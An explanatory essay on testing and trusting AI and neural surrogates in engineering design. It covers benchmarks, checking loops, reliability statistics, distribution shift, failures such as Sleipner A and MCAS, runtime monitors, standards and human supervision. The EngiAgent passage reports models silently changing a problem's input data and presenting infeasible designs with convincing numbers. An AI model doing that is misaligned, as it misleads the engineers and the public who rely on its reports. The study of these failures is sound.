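*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to the common sense engineers need. Its 522 questions are about things that a picture or short video implies but does not show, such as whether a vehicle could fit between two parked cars, or why someone has stopped running after a bus. Reviewers removed questions that anyone could answer by zooming in or that required specialist knowledge. People got 93.1% right. The best of 25 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 44.6%. Giving models tools to manipulate the images narrowed the gap but did not close it.

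The selection of questions favoured people, because Guo and colleagues kept only those on which all the reviewers agreed, about 15% of the original 3,466. That could explain people's high scores, but it doesn't explain the models' low scores. The researchers attributed 53% of 8,573 wrong answers to misperceiving something visible, 41% to a wrong inference about something out of view, and only 5% to faulty logic. On questions about whether someone could use or reach an object, most failures came from misjudging size and fit. A system with this weakness might approve a design for a pump room where maintenance workers couldn't reach the bolts with a spanner.

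Checking one model's answer with a second model would often not help. On questions that at least five models got wrong, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. An independent check needs different information or a different method, and two language models given the same photograph may not provide either.

Older models did even worse on the 85 visual puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which included counting tangled loops. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine puzzles, or 10.6%, while three people averaged 96.1%. OpenAI has released several models since then, so this result is already out of date. On the questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0%, and GPT-6 Astra, released within months of it, scored 53.6%.

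### Proofs and unfamiliar puzzles

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem about the equations for how fluids move. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another famous problem, which bears on how prime numbers are distributed, followed in November, also with the help of AI. Kelly and colleagues mention a reported version of the generalised hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof line by line. These results show that AI systems can sustain a long and original argument and do more than repeat reasoning they have already seen.

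Mathematicians have two advantages over engineers, though. They know exactly what they have to prove, and a proof checker can confirm every step. An engineer choosing a pump for a river intake may use equations for the same kind of flow, but she also has to find out how much silt the river carries and whether the operators will clean the filters.

Systems can also work out the rules of unfamiliar situations. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract, game-like puzzles that come without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it and needed about half as many actions per level as people did, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. That score depended on OpenAI's own software for connecting the model to the puzzles, and the model scored 62.7% with the standard software. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, cautions that closed puzzles with fixed rules do not capture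 real-world complexity.

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% matters when reading engineering test scores because each score measures a model together with the tools and software around it. A firm that connects the same model to its own software may get a different result.

### From good answers to working designs

Language models do best in engineering when they only have to answer a question. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on more than 5,000 questions from nine fields, including civil, electrical and aerospace engineering. The questions ranged from definitions to fault diagnosis, at undergraduate, graduate and professional level. Three other language models marked each answer from one to five by comparing it with a reference answer, which a language model had also written. GPT-5 had the highest average score,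 4.48, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.31. GPT-5's score was only 1.4% lower on graduate questions than on undergraduate ones. All seven models scored lowest on design questions.

Naser and colleagues call the best results near-expert, but no experts took the test for comparison, and none checked the reference answers. The researchers argue that bad reference answers must be rare, because strong models would have contradicted them and lost marks. This pattern appeared in at most 1.7% of the questions. The argument does not cover mistakes that the models share. If they all confused Meyerhof's bearing factor with the larger one, the reference answer and the tested answer could both give a foundation pressure 40% too high, and the tested answer would be marked correct. Even so, GPT-5 dates from 2025 and has much stronger successors, so an engineer can expect a current model to answer most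 textbook questions well.

Simulators give a more direct test of a design. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces EngDesign, a set of 101 design tasks in nine fields. In one kind of task, a model designs a controller that keeps a stirred tank at the right temperature. Many designs would work, so the researchers run the controller in a simulation instead of comparing it with a single correct answer. They measure, for example, how far the temperature overshoots and how long it takes to settle. The best model, OpenAI's o3, met all the requirements in 34.38% of its attempts. None of the 12 models produced a working analogue circuit. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can design.

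*SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer language models in Simulink, a program in which engineers build working models of machines and control systems by connecting blocks. The 101 tasks came from ten fields, including batteries, robotics and fluid systems. Each agent, a language model that can operate software over many steps, received a written specification and could build, run and revise its Simulink model before submitting it. Claude Opus 4.8, working in Anthropic's Claude Code, had the highest overall score, 42.86 out of 100. GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's Codex, scored 41.72. Reference models prepared by experts averaged 96.01.

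A submission first had to exist, run, and contain the required working parts. Opus 4.8 delivered a file in 94.72% of its attempts, the file ran in 86.47%, and it had the required parts in 76.90%. Submissions that failed any of these checks scored zero. The rest received up to six marks out of 100, for qualities such as accuracy and recovery from disturbances, which Zhang and colleagues combined by multiplication:

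S = v₁^w₁ × v₂^w₂ × … × v₆^w₆

where each v is a mark and the weights w add up to one. Suppose that only two marks apply and have equal weight. A design with 90 for accuracy and 40 for recovery scores √(90 × 40) = 60, where an ordinary average would give 65. If it scored zero for recovery, its total would be zero too, however accurate it was. This is a sensible way to mark a controller that works well until something goes wrong. It also makes the scores low, so 42.86 does not mean that 43% of the designs worked.

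Two experts separately rated 30 of the Opus designs without seeing the scores. Their average ratings put the designs in almost the same order as the formula did (a correlation of 0.94). The six systems tested scored lowest on the full range of operating conditions and on recovery after a disturbance, averaging about 28 on each.

Resemblance to the reference model was a poor guide to a design's quality. Experts judged that 39 of the Opus models closely resembled the reference in structure, yet seven of those scored zero. Models with a quite different structure did about as well as the similar ones once they had passed the initial checks. A reviewer who judged designs by their resemblance to familiar ones could therefore approve bad designs and reject good ones. Experts also found that eight of 31 Opus models scoring at least 70 had a severely disordered layout, which would make them hard to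 review or maintain.

Zhang and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which would probably score higher. The gap between answering and designing is likely to persist even as scores change, partly because a mostly right answer can earn four marks out of five, whereas every important detail of a design has to be right at once. Rojas points out that small error rates compound over many steps. At 97% reliability per step, with independent errors, a 23-step task would fail slightly more often than it succeeded. An agent can improve these odds if it notices and fixes its mistakes.

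### Designs that read well and cannot work

Many faulty designs look sound. In *EngiAgent*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) collected 53 open-ended problems from published engineering research, in areas such as scheduling, planning and control. They counted a solution as feasible only if it was consistent with the problem's data and met every mandatory physical, safety and operating constraint. Methods in which a language model writes and runs code produced numerical answers to 33 of the 53 problems (62.26%), but feasible solutions to only three (5.66%).

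Zhou and colleagues describe four common kinds of error. A language model asked to schedule the charging of a housing estate's battery could make any of them. It might propose an "adaptive multi-objective framework" without defining any variable that anyone could calculate. It might change the residents' electricity demand to make the problem easier to solve, without mentioning the change. Its schedule might draw more energy from the battery than the battery can hold. Or it might add so many restrictions that no schedule could satisfy them all. A manager who read only the summary might not notice any of these errors, and the second and third would come with precise-looking numbers.

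Such errors are easy to miss because a language model can easily produce a clear report with the right terminology and a full set of calculations, whether or not the design would work. When a person writes such a report, a reader can reasonably infer that the writer understood the problem, but that inference is much weaker when a model wrote it. Running the code does not show that the design is sound either, since a computer will solve the equations for a bridge with a support in the wrong place.

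Organising the work better helped a great deal, even with models that are now old. Zhou and colleagues assigned analysis, modelling, verification, solving and evaluation to separate agents, with a coordinator that sent faults back to whichever agent could fix them. This raised the share of problems with a feasible solution to 64.15% with GPT-4o and 75.47% with DeepSeek-V3.

### What a checking loop repairs

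Specialised tools can make a similar difference. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on 50 standard structural analysis tasks covering beams, trusses and frames. To succeed, an agent had to build a structural model that matched the reference in its members, supports and loads, and in the calculated forces and movements. With only general guidance, the agents produced a model file in 87.0% of attempts but completed the whole task in 22.0%. With specialised guidance and checks for each type of structure, they completed it in 82.9%. The best model, GLM-5.2, reached 97.3%.

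The comparison changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. The agents were also less consistent than one would expect from the 82.9% figure. They succeeded on all three tries in 67.3% of cases, even though these tasks came with complete instructions.

In a checking loop, software tests a proposed design and returns the faults to the language model, which revises the design. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop built around a numerical simulation of the structure. One of its rules limits the sag of a beam resting on two supports to 1/250 of the span, or 40 mm for a 10-metre beam. If the simulation gives 48.4 mm, the software reports to the model that the beam exceeds the limit by 21% and needs a deeper section or a better grade of material.

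For a rectangular beam of fixed width under the same load, sag is inversely proportional to the cube of the depth. The new depth therefore has to be at least

∛1.21 ≈ 1.07

times the old one, so a beam 500 mm deep needs to be about 533 mm deep, or slightly more to allow for its own extra weight. The language model does not have to know this. It can guess a larger size, and the software will calculate the sag again, for up to ten rounds.

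Across 44 small structures, the share of designs that met the code rose from 56.8% without the loop to 98.6% with it, and the designs used about 5.8% less material. Changing the language model made no detectable difference to compliance, so Luo and colleagues attribute the improvement to the external check rather than the model. The simulation cannot detect whether the model misread the request, for instance by taking the total length of a beam for its span, so the system shows the user a drawing of the structure and waits for confirmation before starting the analysis.

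In *Vibe Building*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to whole buildings. In one test, they let a language model decide whether each design met the code and kept everything else the same. Of the designs it accepted, 58.43% did not comply. This is strong evidence against using a second language model in place of a structural calculation.

Jiang and colleagues then tested the designs from their normal loop with checks the loop had not included. They simulated recorded earthquakes and realistic winds, and checked whether the beams had buildable proportions, with a clear span at least four times the depth. The table gives the percentage of 390 attempts that passed each check.

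| Language model | Code checks in the loop | Earthquake | Wind | Beam proportions | All checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91 | 61 | 70 | 46 | 36 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 62 | 71 | 43 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 77 | 58 | 69 | 35 | 24 |
| GLM 5.2 Fast | 77 | 59 | 67 | 40 | 27 |

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 91% of attempts passed the checks in the loop, but only 36% passed every check. None of the four models is among the strongest now available, though a stronger one would have had no more information about the checks left out of the loop. Jiang and colleagues also built a version with a single rule that enforces the beam proportions from the start. Engineers can make many such fixes once they know what is missing. In Rustell's story of the retaining wall, the design for drained ground would have kept passing a loop's checks because nobody had entered the perched water into the software.

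### Missing information and open-ended work

Most of these tests give the system a complete problem. When assembling EngDesign, Guo and colleagues used a language model to look for tasks with missing or unclear details, then worked with the contributors to fill the gaps. This made the test fairer but removed a difficulty that engineers regularly face. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* does contain incomplete scenes, but it excludes professional knowledge. Neither test would show whether a system could look at a photograph of a slope in London Clay and suspect a drainage problem.

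Qin and colleagues included 50 scenarios with missing data, contradictory requirements, or requests that the software could not handle. An agent passed only if it asked for clarification, recovered from the problem, or declined to run an unsafe analysis. They found that one of the main remaining weaknesses was keeping the details of a structure consistent as the work went on. The scenarios test a valuable habit, but a missing load or support is an obvious gap in a structural model. The omission of an old service trench would not show up this way, because no standard form has a space for it.

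The loop that Jiang and colleagues built can also report that no change available to it will make a building comply, which it did in 8% to 12% of its answers, depending on the language model. Such a report, if correct, would be useful to an engineer because she would know to reconsider the building's shape rather than keep adjusting the columns.

Open-ended research is harder to specify than any of these tasks. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents two research questions from work that was still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that an agent can complete the technical work without producing research that experts on the question will accept.

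Naser and colleagues warn against treating a good ERI score as evidence that a model is ready to make high-stakes decisions, because engineering practice also requires knowledge of the site, the local code and who is liable, which ERI leaves out. Some of this is information that the model did not have. If a firm gave a system its records of earlier projects, the system could find the site that Rustell's engineer remembered, where a trench had altered the drainage. It could also read the local code.

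Other failures occur even when the system has the information it needs. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, people used evidence in the picture that the models overlooked or misread. That is a lack of skill, at least in current systems. But the best OpenAI score rose by more than 20 percentage points within months, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit. Philosophers who think a machine needs a body or a stake in the outcome could point to the remaining gap of about 40 points, but they would need a reason to expect it to last.

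Choosing the right problem is harder to classify. A system would earn no credit on any of the engineering tests for advising a client against the wall they had asked for, because each test scores the design against the stated requirements. Part of the choice also depends on what the client and the neighbours want, which engineering data cannot settle.

Researchers could test whether AI systems fail from lack of skill or lack of information by using finished projects where the ground conditions later became known. Engineers and AI systems would get the same records from the start of each project and the same budget for asking questions, requesting photographs and drilling boreholes. If the systems found as many hidden problems as the engineers did, missing information would explain most of their earlier failures. If they spent the budget on the wrong investigations, they would lack some of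 the engineers' judgement. Some sites would need to have no problems, so that a system would lose marks for always asking for more boreholes.

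## Whether testing can justify trust in conditions not yet met

A checking loop finds only the kinds of fault its developers thought of, and a test score records only how a system did on the cases somebody chose. An engineer who wants to delegate a decision also has to know how often the system will fail on untried cases. Successful tests can establish this on their own only if the new cases resemble the test cases. She can then calculate how many successes she needs, although the number may be too large to achieve.

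### How many successes a claim needs

Suppose a system has a probability p of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, an engineer needs a run of successes so long that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would complete it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

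Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p.

To support a claim that an emergency shutdown system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, engineers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 trials in all. For a system that runs continuously and may fail no more than once in a billion hours, they need about 3 billion hours of running without a failure, or 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take 342 years.

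Two papers from 1993 explained what this means for software on which lives depend. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long engineers should expect to test such software before it fails once. If a system fails on average once in a billion ten-hour missions, the expected wait is about 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

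Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a faultless run tells someone who knows nothing else about the program. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and only a 10% chance of running another 9,000. A requirement of one failure in a billion hours is less extravagant than it may look, because 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

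The limit on testing is much less severe for decisions that come up rarely and that a computer can test quickly. Butler and Finelli's figure of a million years is for a program that receives ten inputs a second. If the program received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take about 16 months. An engineering firm could run 30,000 trial designs through a checking tool in three weeks if each took a minute.

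However, somebody has to know the right answer to all 30,000. Littlewood and Strigini's later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), accepts that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubt is whether the simulated conditions are realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. They also deny having proposed a fixed limit on what testing can establish, and say that the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

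Successful tests also justify trust only in the version tested. Programmers correcting an ordinary program can find the faulty line, though they may introduce another fault. With a neural network, such as the filter that blocked a picture of an Easter cake, nobody knows where the answer went wrong, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out. Retraining changes many weights at once, so a developer who corrects a mistake about clay may cause one about sand, and has to repeat the tests on both.

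Combining several systems could avoid the need for these enormous tests if the systems failed independently. If three programs each failed on one input in a million, two or more would then fail together about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Vision models also share errors, as *Humanity's Sixth Sense* showed.

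### Distribution shift

The rule of 3/p applies only if the trials resemble the conditions of use. Thirty thousand successful tests of a pump controller with clean water are weak evidence that it will work on a river in flood. This problem is called distribution shift, and researchers have measured it in surrogates, which are neural networks trained on the results of conventional simulations. A surrogate can predict in seconds a flow of air or water that a conventional simulation would take hours to calculate.

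*AeroZoo* (Sharpe, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,815 simulated flows around cars, aircraft, machine parts and other bodies in eight kinds of enclosure, such as open air, a road surface or a box with two inlets. When the test cases came from the same mixture as the training cases, the best surrogate model's average error in velocity was 8.2% of the inflow speed, compared with 44% when assuming the same velocity everywhere.

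The researchers then kept whole categories out of the training data. Leaving out all the machine parts, or all the irregular blobs, hardly changed the error on them. Leaving out some kinds of enclosure, or some arrangements of inlets and outlets, multiplied the error on those by 3.8 to 8.4. On unfamiliar enclosures, both surrogates did worse than simply assuming uniform flow. A familiar body in a new setting thus caused more trouble than a new body shape, which is probably the opposite of what a car designer would have expected.

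In *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026) tested surrogates trained on one collection of simulated cars on another collection. One network's error in surface pressure rose from about 4% on the collection it was trained on to 102% on the new one. Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 100%. The new collection also used different simulation software and a different turbulence model, so differences in car shape do not explain the whole error.

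Retraining the network on ten of the new simulations cut its error there to about 20%, but raised its error on the original cars from 4% to 35%. When the researchers mixed some of the original simulations into the retraining, the error on the original cars rose only to about 10%. A firm that adapts a design tool to a new region should therefore retest it on the old one.

Rare failures cause a related difficulty because ordinary records contain few of them. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) estimates the probability that a slope will collapse when the strength of its soil varies from place to place. A simple surrogate model put the probability at 6.7 in 10,000 when it was trained with extra examples from near the point of collapse, and at 16 in 10,000 without them. The error overstated the risk in this case, but an engineer could not assume it would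 do so for another slope.

Surrogates can stay accurate outside their training range. Kunz and Choudhary (2026), in *Mesh Graph Neural Network Framework for Accelerating Finite Element Simulation*, trained a network on 11 plates with holes. In its best case, it accounted for over 97% of the variation in stress on a plate and load that were not in its training data. *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots* (2026) found that one surrogate for flexible robot arms stayed reasonably accurate on designs up to 20% outside its training range. The size of a change is a poor guide to how much it reduces accuracy, so engineers have to test the particular change they expect.

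### Models that score alike and behave differently

Even a good test score may not show what a system has learned. Suppose a firm has settlement records for brick buildings in which every storey weighs the same, and each building has settled 3 mm per storey. One model multiplies 3 mm by the building's weight, measured in brick storeys, and another multiplies it by the number of storeys. Both models fit every record and pass a test on brick buildings left out of the training. Then the firm designs a two-storey archive that weighs as much as eight brick storeys. The weight-based model predicts 24 mm of settlement, and the storey-based model predicts 6 mm.

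D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data. They studied models for images, language and medical records, and found that models differing only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random numbers used in training, could score alike but behave quite differently in new conditions. Distribution shift exposes differences that were already present after training.

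*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) found the same pattern in copies of a speech recogniser that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies' error rates varied by about 1% of the average on easy speech like the training data, and by almost 19% on recordings from elsewhere. The copy with the best score on the familiar speech had the worst score on the outside recordings, so a firm that relied on the first score would have bought the worst copy for speech like the second.

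*When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) comes closer to engineering. The researchers trained a surrogate five times and put each copy into a larger simulation that fed the copy's predictions back to it. The copies lasted between 70 and 102 steps. Two design changes had looked clearly harmful in single trials, but when the researchers repeated the training, the apparent harm could not be distinguished from these chance differences between copies.

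D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests for behaviour the system must have. An engineer who knows that weight causes settlement can keep the number of storeys fixed, double the weight and see whether the predicted settlement rises. She can do the same with the water level behind a retaining wall. Such a test takes seconds and can expose a fault that thousands of ordinary test cases would miss, but she must know which relationships to test.

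### Sleipner A and MCAS

Conventional automation can also fail because of something its tests left out. Neither of the following failures involved a learned system.

In August 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord while its builders were lowering it in the water for a test. A wall cracked, and water came in faster than the pumps could remove it. Nobody died, but the loss was estimated at about $700 million. The designers had used finite element analysis, a simulation that divides a structure into small pieces. The pieces were too large and badly shaped where certain walls met, and the analysis underestimated the shear force there by about 47%. Shear force tends to slide one part of a wall past the next. Some of the steel reinforcement at these joints was also too short.

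A hand calculation would have exposed the error. At a depth of 65 metres, water presses on a wall with about 650 kilopascals. On a strip of wall 1 metre high and 4.4 metres across, roughly as wide as the walls at Sleipner, the total force is about 2,860 kilonewtons. Each end of the strip carries half, or 1,430 kilonewtons. An analysis that was 47% too low would have given about 760 kilonewtons.

This check is independent because it relies only on the balance of forces, not on how anyone divided up the structure. The structural engineers who accepted the analysis should have had the judgement to doubt a precise result where failure would sink the platform. The reviewers working for the builder and the owner should have asked for a separate calculation.

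MCAS was the software that pushed the nose down before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time, and acted when that sensor showed the nose pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

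Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. In practice, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and caused conflicting speed and altitude readings. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the first crew did not know it existed. A congressional investigation found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the outcome catastrophic.

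The software did what its specification required, so engineers could not have found the fault by testing against that specification, however many tests they ran. Somebody had to ask what would happen if the sensor was wrong and whether real pilots would cope with all the warnings at once. Boeing's safety engineers and the managers who approved the larger movement should have reopened the assessment when they made that change. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which had left much of the certification work to Boeing, should have insisted on it.

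### Margins, monitors and restricted ranges

Safety engineers answer the argument about impossibly long tests by saying that they rarely rely on one component being almost perfect. Instead, they design the rest of the system so that the component's failures do little harm.

A safety margin is the oldest way to justify trust in conditions not yet met. If a beam holds 150 tonnes, it will hold 100, so an engineer can design for a larger load than she expects and absorb some error. A factor of 1.5 is enough if the calculated load is up to a third too low. It would not have been enough for Sleipner, where the true shear force was about 1.9 times the calculated one. Littlewood and Strigini add that margins work poorly inside software, which can handle two inputs correctly and fail on one that lies between them. Engineers can still apply a margin to the physical quantity that a learned system predicts,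 if they know roughly how wrong the prediction can be.

A runtime monitor checks a system while it is working. In the Simplex arrangement, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complicated controller runs the equipment until a simple monitor detects that it is approaching a dangerous state. A simple fallback controller then takes over. Suppose a learned controller manages a water tank that overflows at 10 metres. If the level can rise by at most 0.2 metres a minute, and the fallback needs five minutes to shut the inlet, the monitor has to switch over by

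10 − (0.2 × 5) = 9 metres

Below 9 metres, no mistake by the learned controller can make the tank overflow. Engineers can therefore focus on verifying the level sensor, the switch, the inlet valve and the figure of 0.2, rather than the network's millions of weights. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* argues that formal proofs are practical only if designers plan for them from the start, and a monitor this simple makes such a proof realistic.

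A monitor also reduces the amount of testing needed. If the learned controller would let the level get too high on one demand in 1,000, and the monitor and fallback fail on one in 10,000, both will fail together on one in 10 million, provided the failures are independent. Showing the two rates separately takes about 3,000 and 30,000 trials without a failure, whereas testing the combination directly would take 30 million. Independence is again the weak point, because a storm that causes the controller to err may also clog the level sensor. It helps to give the monitor a separate sensor of a different type, a protection that MCAS lacked.

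Other monitors try to detect unfamiliar conditions. *Continually learning neural-operator surrogate for three-dimensional airborne electromagnetic Bayesian inversion* (2026) trains five copies of a surrogate used to map the ground from an aircraft. If their predictions differ by more than a set amount, the software sends the case to a conventional solver. This is a sensible use of underspecification, since copies that agree on familiar cases often diverge on new ones. But Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, warn that unfamiliar input does not always raise the estimated uncertainty, because all the copies can make the same mistake. According to *Structure-preserving variational neural fields* (2026), recent studies have found that several such methods can fail even on inputs moderately outside the training range.

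Known physics provides a better test because it does not come from the training data. *NeuroForge* (2026) checks whether a predicted flow obeys the equations of fluid motion. When a network trained on wing sections predicted the flow around a cylinder, its prediction violated the equations more than usual. The researchers tried only one new shape, and they caution that the check detects local violations but cannot prove that a whole prediction is right.

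Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and efficient steady CFD from surrogate predictions through Newton–Krylov correction*, went further and used the surrogate's prediction only as a starting point, which a conventional solver then corrected. On unfamiliar wing sections, the correction reduced the typical mismatch with the equations by a factor of more than 10 million. Engineers can therefore keep much of the speed gain without having to trust the network's answer, but the solver still depends on a correct description of the problem, as was the case at Sleipner.

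Language models are harder to monitor because few written tasks have equations to check against. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, consider uses such as updating the schedules that control when work crews may enter parts of a nuclear site. They propose having several language models assess each output and a person review it when their assessments differ. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues concede that omissions are a particular problem, because the only sure way to find one is to compare the output with the source material by hand.

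Developers can also restrict a system to a stated range of conditions, called its operational design domain, such as standard culverts on well-surveyed ground. Even a narrow range can contain more combinations than anyone can test. Five variables with ten bands each make 100,000 combinations, so 30,000 trials would leave at least 70% untried. The range also restricts only the variables somebody thought to list, so it would not exclude a site with an undocumented trench.

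### What the standards ask for

Aviation authorities have long accepted critical software without proof of its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini quote a 1992 draft of the industry's software standard, DO-178B, which set no numerical requirement for software errors because no available method could support one. The standard instead specifies a disciplined development process, including tests that trace back to written requirements. Such tracing is difficult for a neural network because no individual weight corresponds to a requirement.

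The European Union Aviation Safety Agency adapted the approach to machine learning in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in 2024. Developers have to define the operational design domain, show that their data cover it, verify the trained model and monitor it in service. The second issue covers systems that assist people or work alongside them and leaves more autonomous ones for later. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates systems whose weights stay fixed in use from those that keep learning, and the agency plans to begin with the fixed ones.

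Nuclear regulators have relied more on limiting how reliable anyone may claim software to be. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidance from 1991 that barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000. Designers had to meet any stricter target with separate safety systems. In 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published principles for AI, in which they advise developers to consider how serious a failure would be and how much the system does on its own.

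Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with protective electrical and electronic systems. The current edition of its main standard, IEC 61508, dates from 2010 and advises against using AI to correct faults above the lowest of its four safety levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that offers guidance but imposes no requirements, is more permissive. It sorts AI technology by whether existing safety standards can cover it fully, only with extra measures, or not at all.

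These documents make it harder to overlook a gap in the data or a missing fallback, but following them does not show how often a system will fail. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on how dependable they could assume a system to be if its developers had followed the standard. The newer guidance on machine learning has had much less time to build up a record.

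### Whether people meet the same standard

Defenders of automation can fairly object that nobody has proved human engineers reliable to these levels either. An engineer who designs 40 structures a year for 40 years completes 1,600. If none fails, the 3/p rule supports a failure rate below about one in 530. Even that is generous, because colleagues checked her designs, the designs had safety margins, and some of her mistakes may never have come to light. The qualified engineers at Sleipner and Boeing missed questions that look obvious afterwards.

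The objection succeeds against anyone who would let a machine replace a fallible person only if it were proven nearly perfect. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about robotic surgery in 1993, arguing that surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. A fair test, which compares the machine with people, is also much shorter than a test for near perfection. If engineers miss a dangerous fault in one design in 100, finding the fault in all 300 representative designs tested would show, with 95% confidence, that a system does better.

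Comparing software with engineers is harder for rare disasters and new conditions. Engineers who work separately make partly different mistakes. If 1,000 firms use the same software, one flaw can affect every wall they design on a certain kind of clay before anyone notices, even if the software makes fewer mistakes overall. Once somebody finds the flaw, the developer can correct every copy at once, but that won't fix the walls already built.

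People have also long worked in unfamiliar conditions, and engineering firms have built their reviews and margins around the mistakes people are known to make. Nobody has a comparable record for learned systems, which can make different kinds of mistakes, such as relying on the number of storeys instead of the weight. This objection is a reason to collect such a record, and it may no longer hold once one exists.

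Littlewood and Strigini suggest that the authorities could set a less strict requirement for a new system at first, and treat that openly as a decision about acceptable risk. A water company might let a learned controller run ten small reservoirs, each with a separate monitor. A year without a failure would give about 88,000 hours of evidence, enough to support a rate below one failure in 29,000 hours. That rate is far higher than one failure in a billion hours, but it may be lower than that of the company's own operators, which the company can check if it has kept records of their failures.

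## Whether people can supervise automated decisions, and stay able to

An engineer who keeps the final say over an automated decision protects the public only if she notices when the machine is wrong and corrects it without adding mistakes of her own. In experiments, people often fail to do this, especially when the machine is better at the task than they are. They may also lose the skills they need, or never acquire them, because the machine does the work they used to learn from. The results depend heavily on how people and machines share the work, though. In a large trial of breast screening, one arrangement did better than two radiologists working without AI.

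### The ironies of automation

By the early 1980s engineers had automated much of the work of running power stations and chemical plants. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers who automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable still leave those operators the tasks the designers don't know how to automate. Usually the operators have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

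Operators who rarely control a plant get worse at it. A skilled operator can move the output smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing above and below the target. A skilled operator who has spent years watching screens may perform like a beginner, and will have to take over just when the plant is behaving strangely. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time.

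Monitoring is also difficult because even highly motivated people cannot watch something effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem because, as Bainbridge remarked, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank starts to leak, for example, the controller may keep opening the inlet further, and the level will look normal until the inlet is fully open.

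A computer is used because it makes the decisions better than a person, yet a person has to judge whether it is making them well. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. That description fits a controller that makes rapid decisions by a method its supervisor cannot follow, but it is less true of many engineering designs, because an answer can be much easier to check than to find. At Sleipner, for example, a short hand calculation would have exposed the error in a large simulation.

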